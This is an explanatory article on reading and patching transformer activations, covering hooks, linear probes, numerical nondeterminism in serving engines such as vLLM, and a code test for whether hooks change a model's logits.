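# Inspecting Neural Network Activations Without Altering the Model: Linear Probes and Activation Patching

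## What are activations, and what does it mean to inspect them?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. A language model, for instance, takes in a piece of text and produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Along the way, the network computes many intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations. These numbers are stored in the computer's memory, so whoever runs the network can look at them.

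Interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, relies largely on access to their activations. Some experiments only copy activations. For example, a researcher might collect them for several thousand sentences and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether each sentence is in the past tense. Other experiments overwrite activations. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation in one run of the network with the corresponding one from another run and measures how the output changes. Neither method changes the numbers the network learned in training, so people describe both as ways of studying a model without altering it. That description can mean several things, some of which are true of copying but not of overwriting.

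### One prompt, from text to next token

Most language models today are transformers, a network design from 2017. The documentation for nnsight, a software library for working with the internals of models, uses OpenAI's GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, as its example, with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

Before the network computes anything, a program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The eight words here become ten tokens because "Eiffel" is split into three. The network then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In this version of GPT-2, each vector is a list of 768 numbers.

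The ten vectors pass through twelve blocks. Each block contains an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and each of these layers computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two additions in block $l$, at token position $i$, as

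$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after block $l$, and FFN (feedforward network) is another name for the MLP. The formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer.

The attention term depends on $X_{\le i}$, the vectors at position $i$ and every position before it, while the MLP term depends only on the vector at position $i$. So only attention can bring information about the Eiffel Tower to the last token, "of", where the network predicts the next token. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each position up to $i$, multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own matrices, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. An MLP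 multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list (3,072 numbers in GPT-2), passes each entry through a fixed nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 768 numbers. The entries of the longer list are called neurons.

After the twelfth block, the network multiplies each vector by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one. Only the logits at the last position matter for continuing the text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that only this position has access to the entire prompt, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the highest logit at the last position is the one for "Paris".

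A forward pass, or run, is one computation from tokens to logits. Each run yields one new token. To generate longer text, the software appends that token to the input and starts another run. For example, three runs starting from the shorter prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" produce "the middle of".

### Activations and weights

Activations are all the values the network computes between tokens and logits, including the neurons' values, each head's output and the residual stream. For the example's ten tokens, the residual stream after one block is a 10-by-768 grid, or 7,680 numbers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, and Elhage and colleagues report tens of thousands of numbers per position for large models.

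Researchers often work with the residual stream because it connects a transformer's components. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel carrying information between them across layers and positions. A copy of the stream after block six, at all ten positions, therefore contains all the information that blocks seven to twelve receive.

The weights are the entries of the matrices, about 124 million numbers in this GPT-2. Training sets them, and the network then applies the same weights to every prompt, but the activations depend on the prompt. Changing "Eiffel" to "Tokyo" changes the activations at the later positions but not at the first token, "The", because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares the weights to a compiled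 computer program and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs.

Despite their name, "attention weights" are activations, because the network recomputes them on every run. They set how much each position contributes to an attention head.

### Hooks

The software that runs a model normally discards activations once later layers no longer need them. To access one, a researcher attaches a hook, a piece of code that receives the activation when the run reaches a chosen point in the network. According to *The Hook System*, a page in the manual for TransformerLens, another interpretability library, the run continues with the original value if the hook returns nothing. If the hook returns numbers of the same shape, they replace the original, and every later layer computes from them.

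Here, reading an activation means copying it while the run continues with the original. TransformerLens can copy every activation in a run with a single command, which stores each copy under the activation's name.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, for example, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They gave it the prompt "The truth is the" and, at the last token, set three neurons in one MLP layer to 10. The model then produced "lie" rather than "truth". The hook took six lines of code, including the line that removed it.

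Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also formally distinguish reading activations from writing them. They treat the forward pass as a graph, with arrows from each value to the operations that use it. An experiment adds a small graph to this one. Arrows from the model's values into the experiment are getters, and arrows from the experiment's values back into the model's operations are setters. An experiment that only reads has no setters, so no path leads from the added code to the logits, but a single setter creates one. An experiment cannot read a value and write to a point upstream of it in the same run, because that would create a loop in which the value depends on itself.

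### Invasive access and undisturbed computation

Hooks require access that most users of commercial models lack. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights, activations and gradients (which show how small changes would move the output) and train the model further. Grey-box access lies between them and may include some activations. Behavioural testing, where someone asks a model questions and grades the answers, needs only black-box access.

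Inspecting activations is invasive in the sense that it requires access to the inside of the network. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the word this way when they write that openly downloadable models allow "much more invasive experimentation" than commercial interfaces do. Inspection does not change the model's computation, because copying a number from memory leaves the original in place and the next layer receives the same input.

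Tong and Yu (2026) apply this reasoning in *Bypass Observation*, which proposes fitting models with permanent read-only outlets at selected layers. They compare the readout to a film's subtitles, which an editor can rewrite without changing the film. They argue that the model's output stays the same provided that execution is deterministic (the same input always gives the same result) and that the computer uses identical numerical kernels, the low-level routines that carry out the arithmetic, with and without the outlet. The paper is purely conceptual, so whether running software meets these conditions has to be measured.

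Reading activations takes time and memory, even when it doesn't change the model's answer. If the outlet converts the stream into scores for the full vocabulary at every layer, Tong and Yu estimate that this adds about 31% to the model's arithmetic for Llama 2 70B and 241% for Llama 3 8B. The increase is larger for Llama 3 8B because it has a much larger vocabulary relative to its width. The paper treats this overhead separately from whether reading interferes with the model.

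### Recording from networks and from brains

Activity is far easier to record in an artificial neural network than in a brain, for reasons listed in Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Neuroscientists can record only a limited number of neurons, for a limited number of stimuli. Probes cannot stay in a brain indefinitely, and the neurons themselves change over time. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron on millions of inputs, without recording noise, and can later return to exactly the same neurons.

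Replacing activations also has a counterpart in biology. Optogenetics, which Olah calls a major advance, lets neuroscientists temporarily silence neurons or force them to fire. The same manipulation is trivial in an artificial network. Different laboratories can also study the same artificial neuron. For example, anyone with a copy of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, can study neuron 447 in layer 4c, which detects cars.

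These advantages improve the recording, but even a perfect recording can be hard to interpret. Olah considers separating correlation from causation one of the hardest problems in understanding artificial neurons. A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs might detect the whole head, only an ear, or something that tends to appear alongside dogs.

### Three meanings of "unaltered"

The claim that a method leaves a model unaltered may mean that the weights stay the same, that the output of the inspected run stays the same, or that the model's later behaviour on new prompts stays the same. Which of these are true depends on whether researchers read the activations, patch them, or train the model on what they read from them.

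| | Weights stay the same | Output of this run stays the same | Later behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Yes | Yes, if the arithmetic stays identical | Yes |
| Activation patching | Yes | No; the experiment sets out to change it | Yes, once the hook is gone |
| Training the model on what was read | No | Yes; the run ended before the update | No |

A model's behaviour can change without any change to its weights. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) cites five families of techniques that do this by intervening on the model's activations. Checking the weights would not reveal such an intervention, even while it is active.

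For patching, the entry in the last column holds only if the code removes its hooks after each run. TransformerLens' reference page for *HookedRootModule* warns that hooks persist between runs until someone removes them, so a forgotten patch would keep changing outputs. The library's command for running a model with temporary hooks removes them at the end by default. The entry also assumes a fresh prompt. Within one conversation, a token generated in a patched run becomes part of the next run's input, so it can influence later output even after the hook is removed.

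The bottom row concerns training the model itself. Fitting a probe to copied activations changes only the probe, but a developer could also reward the model based on a readout of its activations. Tong and Yu point out that this can change the model even if the readout stays frozen. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) adjusts the model's weights to raise the score it gets from the readout. This happens after the run that was read, so it doesn't affect that run's output, but the next prompt goes to a model with different weights.

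## Does reading an activation change the model's output?

In exact arithmetic, it cannot. A network is a chain of steps, and each step $f_j$ computes new activations $h_j$ from the previous ones:

$$h_j = f_j(h_{j-1}) \quad (j = 1, \dots, L), \qquad \text{logits} = g(h_L)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedded prompt. A hook that reads after step $k$ adds one operation, $c = h_k$. None of the later functions takes $c$ as an input, so every step up to the logits gives the same result as it would without the hook. Reading at more steps doesn't weaken the argument, and neither does running a probe on the copies, because whatever the probe computes from $c$ lies outside the chain too. (What someone then does with the probe's score, such as blocking an answer, is a separate matter.)

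Identical logits lead to identical text if the software chooses tokens in the same way. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, so the choice depends only on the logits. Sampling from the probabilities also depends on random numbers, so both runs need the same seed, the value that starts the random-number generator.

Computers round their results, but a rounded step still gives the same result from the same input, so rounding alone doesn't invalidate the argument. The argument also assumes Tong and Yu's condition that the computer uses the same kernels with and without the hook, and this assumption can fail. A model's code specifies what to compute, but other software determines the order and precision of the computation on the graphics processor (GPU), and a hook can affect how it does so.

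### Hooks in a serving engine

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland tested this assumption in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. The paper presents DMI-Lib, a tool that copies activations out of a model while it serves users. The researchers ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine built for speed, and compared the output with and without a hook at each of several points in a layer.

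They did this in two number formats, fp32 and bf16. fp32 uses 32 bits per number, 23 of them for the binary digits after the leading 1. bf16 saves memory and time by using only 16 bits, seven of them for those digits.

Most hooks left the output bitwise identical. In bf16, which is less precise than fp32, these included hooks on the residual stream, the MLP, the attention layer's output and the final logits. The exceptions were hooks on queries and keys, the vectors an attention head compares across positions to compute its attention weights. These hooks changed the output in bf16 but not in fp32.

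The hook causes this by preventing the compiler from fusing operations. To save time, a compiler often combines several operations into one, so that the GPU runs them in a single pass and keeps the intermediate results at higher precision. A hook between two of those operations forces the GPU to write the intermediate result to memory in the model's storage format and start the next operation from the stored number. Just above 1, for example, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078, so an intermediate result of 1.003 is stored as 1.0. In fp32, the stored number has the same precision as the intermediate result, so nothing is lost.

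The hook still makes an exact copy, but the number it copies was rounded. The run without a hook never produced that rounded number because it kept the value inside the fused operation.

Only queries and keys are affected, probably because they go through more processing than the value vectors, which carry the content that a head adds up. In *qwen3 dflash*, vLLM's code for a related Qwen3 model, queries and keys are normalised and then rotated to encode their position, while values go straight to the attention step. A compiler therefore has extra operations to fuse for queries and keys.

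DMI-Lib's hooks could not reach the attention scores or attention weights. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention fuse the calculation and never store the full table of weights, so there is nothing in memory to copy. To read the weights, a researcher has to rewrite the fused code or switch to a slower implementation that stores them.

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool for vLLM, whose interface separates reading activations from overwriting them. Passive programming saves chosen activations and keeps generation intact, while active programming alters activations. One passive example is a probe that estimates, before the model produces its first token, whether the answer will be a hallucination. An active example adds a vector to the residual stream to make the model follow instructions more closely.

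In passive mode, vLLM Hook works around fused attention by saving queries and keys and recomputing the attention weights afterwards. Hooks on queries and keys changed the output in DMI-Lib's bf16 test. The two tools capture these vectors differently, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to measure whether passive mode leaves generation unchanged rather than assume so from its design.

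### The cost of reading

Reading an activation slows the model down mostly when the model has to wait for the copy. Ordinary hooks in PyTorch, the library most of these models run in, are Python functions that interrupt the GPU's work. They also prevent the engine from replaying a recorded sequence of operations (a CUDA graph), which is faster than issuing the operations one by one. DMI-Lib instead copies the activation to a buffer on the GPU and lets the run continue while a separate process moves the data to the computer's main memory.

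Yu and colleagues compared the overhead of DMI-Lib, PyTorch hooks and nnsight on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. With seven hooks per layer (224 to 280 in total), overhead averaged 3.6% for DMI-Lib, 46.9% for PyTorch hooks and 62.3% for nnsight. With one hook per layer and two at the end, it averaged 1.9% for DMI-Lib and 39.1% for nnsight. The results come from DMI-Lib's developers, but the gap is large and the explanation for it is plausible.

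The slowdown can be much more noticeable to someone waiting for an answer. At one request per second, an earlier version of vLLM Hook raised the median time to the first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds. It copied each activation to main memory before the model continued. Version 1 keeps the CUDA graphs by default and, according to Ko and colleagues, slows generation only a little.

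No tool can copy everything without slowing the model, because the connection between the GPU and main memory has limited capacity. When DMI-Lib tried to copy 325 activations per run, including full tables of attention weights, its overhead rose to between 575% and 726%, compared with 807% for PyTorch hooks. DMI-Lib can skip the copies for some requests, which cut the overhead from 692% to 56% in one overloaded test. Every request still gets an answer, but the recorded data has gaps, which could matter more than the delay for a safety monitor.

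### Outputs vary without hooks too

A served model can give different answers to the same prompt even with no hook attached. This is partly because a sum depends on the order of the additions when each one is rounded. For example, bf16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPUs usually add in fp32 and round to bf16 afterwards, which makes such differences much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

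Many activations are sums of thousands of products. The GPU splits such a sum into parts, computes them in parallel and combines the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that the software chooses the split according to the shapes of the matrices. Those shapes depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU processes together. The GPU may therefore add the products for a prompt in a different order when it processes that prompt with three others than when it processes it with fifteen.

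Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, credits Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this in 2025 as the main source of variation in served models under greedy decoding. The variation looks random to users because they can't see or control the batch size, which changes with server traffic.

Cankaya found that repeated runs of a model matched bit for bit when the type of GPU, the software, the number format, the batch size and the division of the model across GPUs all stayed the same, even with none of the settings that enforce determinism turned on. The tests covered several families of models on unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, typically with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Two cards of the same type gave the same results, and the content of the other requests in a batch never affected them.

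The only exception was some code for models with weights compressed to integers, which adds partial sums in whatever order they arrive. Qwen3 8B, for example, gave different results on repeated runs with one such piece of code and identical results with another. Outside such cases, if a researcher holds everything else fixed, any difference between a run with hooks and a run without them comes from the hooks.

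Engineers can also remove the dependence on batch size by making the GPU add numbers in the same order every time. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab's code for this reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own version.

### From rounding differences to different text

Khatri's study examines how much these differences matter to someone reading activations. It covers three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B) at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in three number formats (fp32, bf16 and fp16). Like bf16, fp16 uses 16 bits, but it keeps ten binary digits instead of bf16's seven. In exchange, fp16 can't represent numbers above 65,504. Gemma's activations exceeded that limit and turned into invalid values, so Khatri excluded Gemma in fp16.

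The inputs were 10,662 sentences from film reviews, 5,159 text messages (some of them spam) and 817 questions from a test of truthfulness. The model generated 20 tokens for each input by greedy decoding. Khatri saved the residual stream at four depths, at the last token of the prompt and at the fifth, tenth and twentieth generated tokens.

Changing only the batch size in bf16 moved the activations at the end of the prompt by about 1% of their length in Llama and Qwen, and by about 0.5% in Gemma. The shift was about an eighth as large in fp16, as expected, since fp16 has three more binary digits of precision ($2^3 = 8$). In fp32, almost all the activations in Llama and Qwen were bitwise identical, and Gemma's differed by about five parts in ten million. The differences hardly grew from one block to the next.

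Changing the batch size in bf16 altered Gemma's activations slightly more than switching from fp32 to bf16 did. A researcher who matches the number format but ignores the batch size may therefore leave the larger difference in place. This comparison covers only Gemma because the fp32 versions of the other two models needed a different GPU.

Small shifts in the activations can change the output text. If two tokens have almost the same logit, a rounding difference can decide which is higher, and the model then continues from a different token. The table shows how often the text changed, and how often a probe's prediction changed, when only the batch size differed.

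| Number format | First generated token differs | Twentieth token differs | Probe verdict changes at end of prompt | Probe verdict changes at twentieth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| fp16 (without Gemma) | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.018% | 0.63% |
| bf16 | 2.1% | 25% | 0.14% | 3.6% |

In bf16, changing the batch size gave a quarter of the texts a different token by the twentieth step. In fp32, none of the 5,610 comparisons for each model showed any difference.

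Khatri trained 768 probes on activations at batch size 4 to identify either positive reviews among the film reviews or spam among the text messages. Some probes were linear and others were small neural networks. Khatri then tested each one on activations from the other batch sizes and formats. At the end of the prompt, no probe's accuracy changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. Across all the changes of batch size and format, 0.076% of individual classifications flipped, or about one in 1,300.

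Verdicts changed more often on generated text, mainly because the text itself had changed. At the twentieth token, 12.9% of verdicts flipped where the two runs had produced different tokens, compared with only 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched. The flips went in both directions about equally often, so they largely cancelled out in the accuracy. At the twentieth token, 2.76% of verdicts flipped, but accuracy changed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points.

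Probe classifications were more stable than the model's next-token predictions. In bf16, changing the batch size flipped 0.14% of probe classifications at the end of the prompt and 2.1% of next tokens. A probe distinguishes between two classes that are usually far apart, whereas the model selects from more than 100,000 tokens, and the top two sometimes have nearly equal probabilities.

These results may be optimistic for safety monitors. Recognising spam is an easy task, and a monitor that has to catch rare, subtle cases may have many more inputs close to its threshold. Production servers also use batches larger than 16, and their batch sizes vary more. Still, the study shows that the output of a model served in bf16 varies with the number of other users even without a hook. DMI-Lib's query and key hooks add rounding differences to that existing variation.

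### How a careless reading changes the run

The argument at the start of this section applies to hooks that only copy activations, but a hook written for that purpose can accidentally do more.

The simplest mistake is to return a value from a hook. In TransformerLens, whatever a hook returns replaces the activation. Returning the original unchanged is harmless, as is patching a run with its own activations. But if a hook converts the activation to a smaller format to save disk space, and returns the converted version as well as storing it, the run continues from the converted numbers. This is easy to miss in Python's one-line functions (lambdas), which always return the result of their expression.

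A hook can also change the model's output by editing what looks like a copy of an activation. In PyTorch, the line `saved = activation` only gives the same data a second name, so if the hook then subtracts the average from `saved` in place, the next layer receives the altered numbers. Researchers use `detach` to block gradients while a probe trains, but it doesn't prevent this, because its result still shares memory with the original. The command `clone` makes a real copy. Without one, a later operation in the model can also overwrite the shared memory, which leaves the output correct but the saved activation wrong.

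A hook that only reads activations can also change the output if it uses random numbers. Suppose it saves a random sample of positions, using the same random-number generator that is later used to sample the next token. Token sampling then gets different random numbers than it would have without the hook. The logits stay the same, but the model may produce a different token. Giving the hook its own generator prevents this.

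A researcher who wants to read attention weights may first have to switch to an attention implementation that stores them. The new implementation rounds differently, which can change the model's output. Cankaya found that the choice of attention implementation generally affects the results more than the batch size does.

*Numerical Discrepancy Between torch.nn.attention.flex_attention and F.scaled_dot_product_attention*, a post on PyTorch's user forum, illustrates how such differences can build up. The poster ran the same batch through two attention implementations and found that the share of values differing by more than a small tolerance was 0.1% in the first layer, 17.5% in the third and 46% in the ninth. These figures may not be typical, since the poster used an unusual custom mask and asked whether the cause might be a bug. In any case, comparing a fused run without hooks to an unfused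 run with hooks can't show what effect the hooks had.

Loading a model into an interpretability library may also change its weights. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, a listing of the library's source code, includes a module for processing weights. Such processing rewrites the matrices to make them easier to analyse, for example by merging the scaling factors of layer normalisation into the matrix that follows. In exact arithmetic, the model's probabilities stay the same, though the logits may all shift by the same amount. The activations at some points change, so a probe trained on the processed version may fail on the original.

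Finally, reading activations can change the batch. Copies take up GPU memory, leaving less for requests. With DMI-Lib attached to Qwen3-14B, the largest batch that fit on one GPU fell from 124 to 116. Slower processing can also change which requests a busy server groups together. The copied values don't enter the computation, but a different batch may change the order of additions, and in bf16 that is sometimes enough to change a word in the output.

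### A test with hooks on and off

Anyone who can run the model can check whether their own hooks change its output. The test is to run the same input in the same batch with the hooks off and on, and compare every logit. TransformerLens makes this short, because its command for saving activations, `run_with_cache`, also returns the logits, as *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* demonstrates. With a model already loaded, the code could look like this:

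```python
prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"

with torch.no_grad():
    torch.manual_seed(0)
    off_1 = model(prompt)
    torch.manual_seed(0)
    off_2 = model(prompt)
    torch.manual_seed(0)
    on, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)

print(torch.equal(off_1, off_2))
print(torch.equal(off_1, on))
```

The two runs without saving come first to check whether the setup is repeatable. If their outputs differ, something other than saving is the cause, perhaps code that adds numbers in an unpredictable order, and the third run can't be interpreted yet. If the first two match and the third doesn't, saving the activations has changed the output. Turning on half of the hooks at a time then narrows down which one is responsible.

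The comparison has to be exact, because a function such as `torch.allclose`, which accepts small differences, would miss the rounding errors the test is meant to find. Comparing the generated text would miss even more, since most rounding differences don't change the next word. PyTorch doesn't treat invalid values (NaNs) as equal, so a model that overflows, as Gemma did in fp16, fails the test even when compared with itself.

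A hook that should change the output, such as one that returns zeros, is also a useful control. If the logits still match, the hook probably never ran, and the earlier match is not evidence that reading activations leaves the output unchanged.

For longer text, the researcher should feed both runs the same tokens and compare the logits at every step. Otherwise, once the generated texts differ by one token, the two runs have different inputs, and their later logits will differ for that reason alone. Cankaya used this method, called teacher forcing, to compare generation under different conditions.

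A serving engine needs more care because it forms its own batches. The researcher can send a fixed group of requests to an otherwise idle server, or turn on vLLM's batch-invariant mode. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, an engineer's blog post, explains that this mode replaces the usual matrix multiplication with a version that adds in the same order for any batch size, and makes FlashAttention process each query in one piece. The post describes a failure of batch invariance on one type of GPU, so the researcher may also want to check that two runs without hooks match in this mode.

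The test should use the same software as the application. Without a compiler, PyTorch normally stores the result of each operation before starting the next, so there are few fused operations for a hook to interrupt. A match in TransformerLens is therefore weak evidence that the same model will match on vLLM. Software updates are another reason to repeat the test. In Cankaya's experiments, major updates to the GPU's math libraries changed activations by 1% to 5% without a hook.

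## How is a linear probe trained, and what does its score measure?

A linear probe predicts a label from a saved activation by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight, adding up the results and comparing the total with a threshold. Its score measures how well it predicts labels for inputs that weren't used to train it.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes as a general tool for studying neural networks. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. Unlike a thermometer, a probe has to learn from data, so its readings depend on how the researcher trained it.

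### From a label to a test score

To train the past-tense probe mentioned earlier, the researcher labels each sentence positive (past tense) or negative. They then run the sentences through the model and save one activation vector for each, such as the residual stream after block six at the last token. For GPT-2, this gives a table where each row contains a sentence's 768 activation values and its label.

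Saving the activations to disk speeds up training, because training goes over the same examples many times. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images per second by running an image-recognition network, but 6,000 per second by reading saved activations.

The researcher fits the probe on part of the table, often 80%, and tests it on the rest. Comparing several layers or settings requires a third part, the validation set, because if the researcher chose between them using the test set, the winner's score would be partly luck. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) fits its probes on training data and selects the trained probes by their validation scores. When examples are scarce, a common alternative is five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four.

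Related examples should all go in either the training set or the test set. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained probes on a version of GPT-4o to predict whether its answers to factual questions were correct. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. Every answer to a question therefore had the same label, so a probe could predict the label from the question alone if that question had appeared in training. To prevent this, they excluded training questions from the test set. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) similarly uses cross-validation that keeps examples from the same passage together.

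The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so many studies instead report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### A probe in two dimensions

The simplest way to fit a probe is to take the difference of means. In a model whose activations have only two numbers, two past-tense sentences might give the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), and two other sentences might give (0, 1) and (2, −1).

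The average of the positives is (2, 2) and the average of the negatives is (1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (1, 2), the direction from the negatives to the positives. The probe uses 1 and 2 as its weights, so the score of an activation $(x, y)$ is $x + 2y$. A natural threshold is 3.5, the score of the point halfway between the averages, (1.5, 1).

| Activation | Label | Score | Prediction |
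|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | Positive | 5 | Positive |
| (1, 3) | Positive | 7 | Positive |
| (0, 1) | Negative | 2 | Negative |
| (2, −1) | Negative | 0 | Negative |
| (2, 0.5) | New sentence | 3 | Negative |

The probe classifies all four training points correctly, which means little because they determined its weights. It classifies the new sentence as negative because its score of 3 is below the threshold. If the sentence is in the past tense, this is an error and lowers the probe's accuracy. The AUROC doesn't fall, because 3 is still higher than the scores of both negatives.

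In general, with $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ as the average activations of the two classes, the probe's weights are

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

and it predicts "positive" for an activation $h$ when $w \cdot h$ exceeds $w \cdot (\mu_+ + \mu_-)/2$. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe. They used it to distinguish true statements from false ones, such as claims about which country a city is in.

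### Logistic and softmax probes

Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that best predict the training labels. It turns the score $s = w \cdot h + b$ into a probability, where the number $b$ sets the threshold:

$$p = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

For $N$ examples with labels $y_i$ (1 for positive, 0 for negative), training minimises

$$L(w, b) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \right] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

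The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the probe gives the right label a high probability and large when the probe is confidently wrong. It is 0.69 when the right label gets a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it gets 0.01. The second term penalises large weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses both terms, with $\alpha$ tuned on separate development data.

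Alain and Bengio used the version for more than two classes. Their probe has a matrix $W$ with one row of weights per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

The loss for each example is again minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class.

Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest loss. For a positive example, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, which is convex in the score $s$ because its second derivative, $\sigma(s)(1 - \sigma(s))$, is always positive. The same holds for a negative example. Because the score depends linearly on $w$ and $b$, each example's loss is also convex in $w$ and $b$, and a sum of convex functions is convex. With the penalty included, two researchers who use the same data and settings should therefore get the same weights,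 apart from small numerical differences.

The penalty also matters when the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some weighted sum and threshold separates every positive from every negative. Without a penalty, the probe can always lower its loss by scaling up its weights, so they grow without limit. Their direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. In the two-dimensional example, that direction is (1, 1), with a threshold of 2.5. The new sentence at (2, 0.5) falls exactly on this boundary, whereas the difference of means put it on the negative side. Both probes classify the four training points perfectly, so we can't tell from the training data alone which is better.

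### Keeping the training away from the model

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. For a logistic probe, the gradient of the loss on one example is $(p - y)h$ with respect to the probe's weights and $(p - y)w$ with respect to the activation. If the software passed the second gradient back through the layers, it could adjust the model's weights to make the label easier to predict.

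A stop-gradient operation keeps the probe's training from changing the model by treating the activation as a constant. It is called `stop_gradient` in TensorFlow and `detach` in PyTorch. Alain and Bengio draw it as a diode, an electrical component that lets current flow in only one direction, because activations reach the probe but gradients don't flow back. The operation is unnecessary when the probe trains on activations saved to disk, since gradients then have no path to the model. It is also unnecessary for a difference-of-means probe, which is computed without gradients.

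When a probe predicts the same labels as the model, researchers may also want to train the probe on data the model was not trained on, because a model may separate its training examples better than new ones. In *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier on 30,000 images, fixed its weights, and then trained probes on 10,000 others.

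### Probes at every depth

Alain and Bengio first tried their probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Even before training, when the network's weights were random, probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% deeper in the network. Most of the improvement came from the first ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. A good probe score therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned anything about the label. After training, the error fell at almost every step through the network.

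Another experiment used ResNet-50, a network already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Linear probes predicted the category from the network's input and from the output of each of its 16 blocks. Their error rate was 0.99 at the input, hardly better than guessing, and 0.31 after the last block.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the probes on later blocks received more numbers as input. ResNet-50 stores its activations as a stack of grids, called channels, and the researchers averaged each grid to a single number. The number of channels grows from 256 in the early blocks to 2,048 in the last ones. But the error also fell between blocks with the same number of channels, and the size of the probe can't explain that drop.

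| Blocks | Channels | Error after the first of these blocks | Error after the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Probes can also reveal faults that don't show up in the model's accuracy. Alain and Bengio built a digit classifier with 128 layers, far too deep to train in the usual way, and added a connection that skipped the first half. The network then learned to classify digits, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped layers.

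### Why deeper layers can be easier to probe

At first sight, it is odd that a label should become easier to predict after more processing. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it can't add information about the input. The data processing inequality states this formally. If $I(y; h_k)$ is the mutual information between the label and the activations at layer $k$, or how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label, then

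$$I(y; h_{k+1}) \le I(y; h_k)$$

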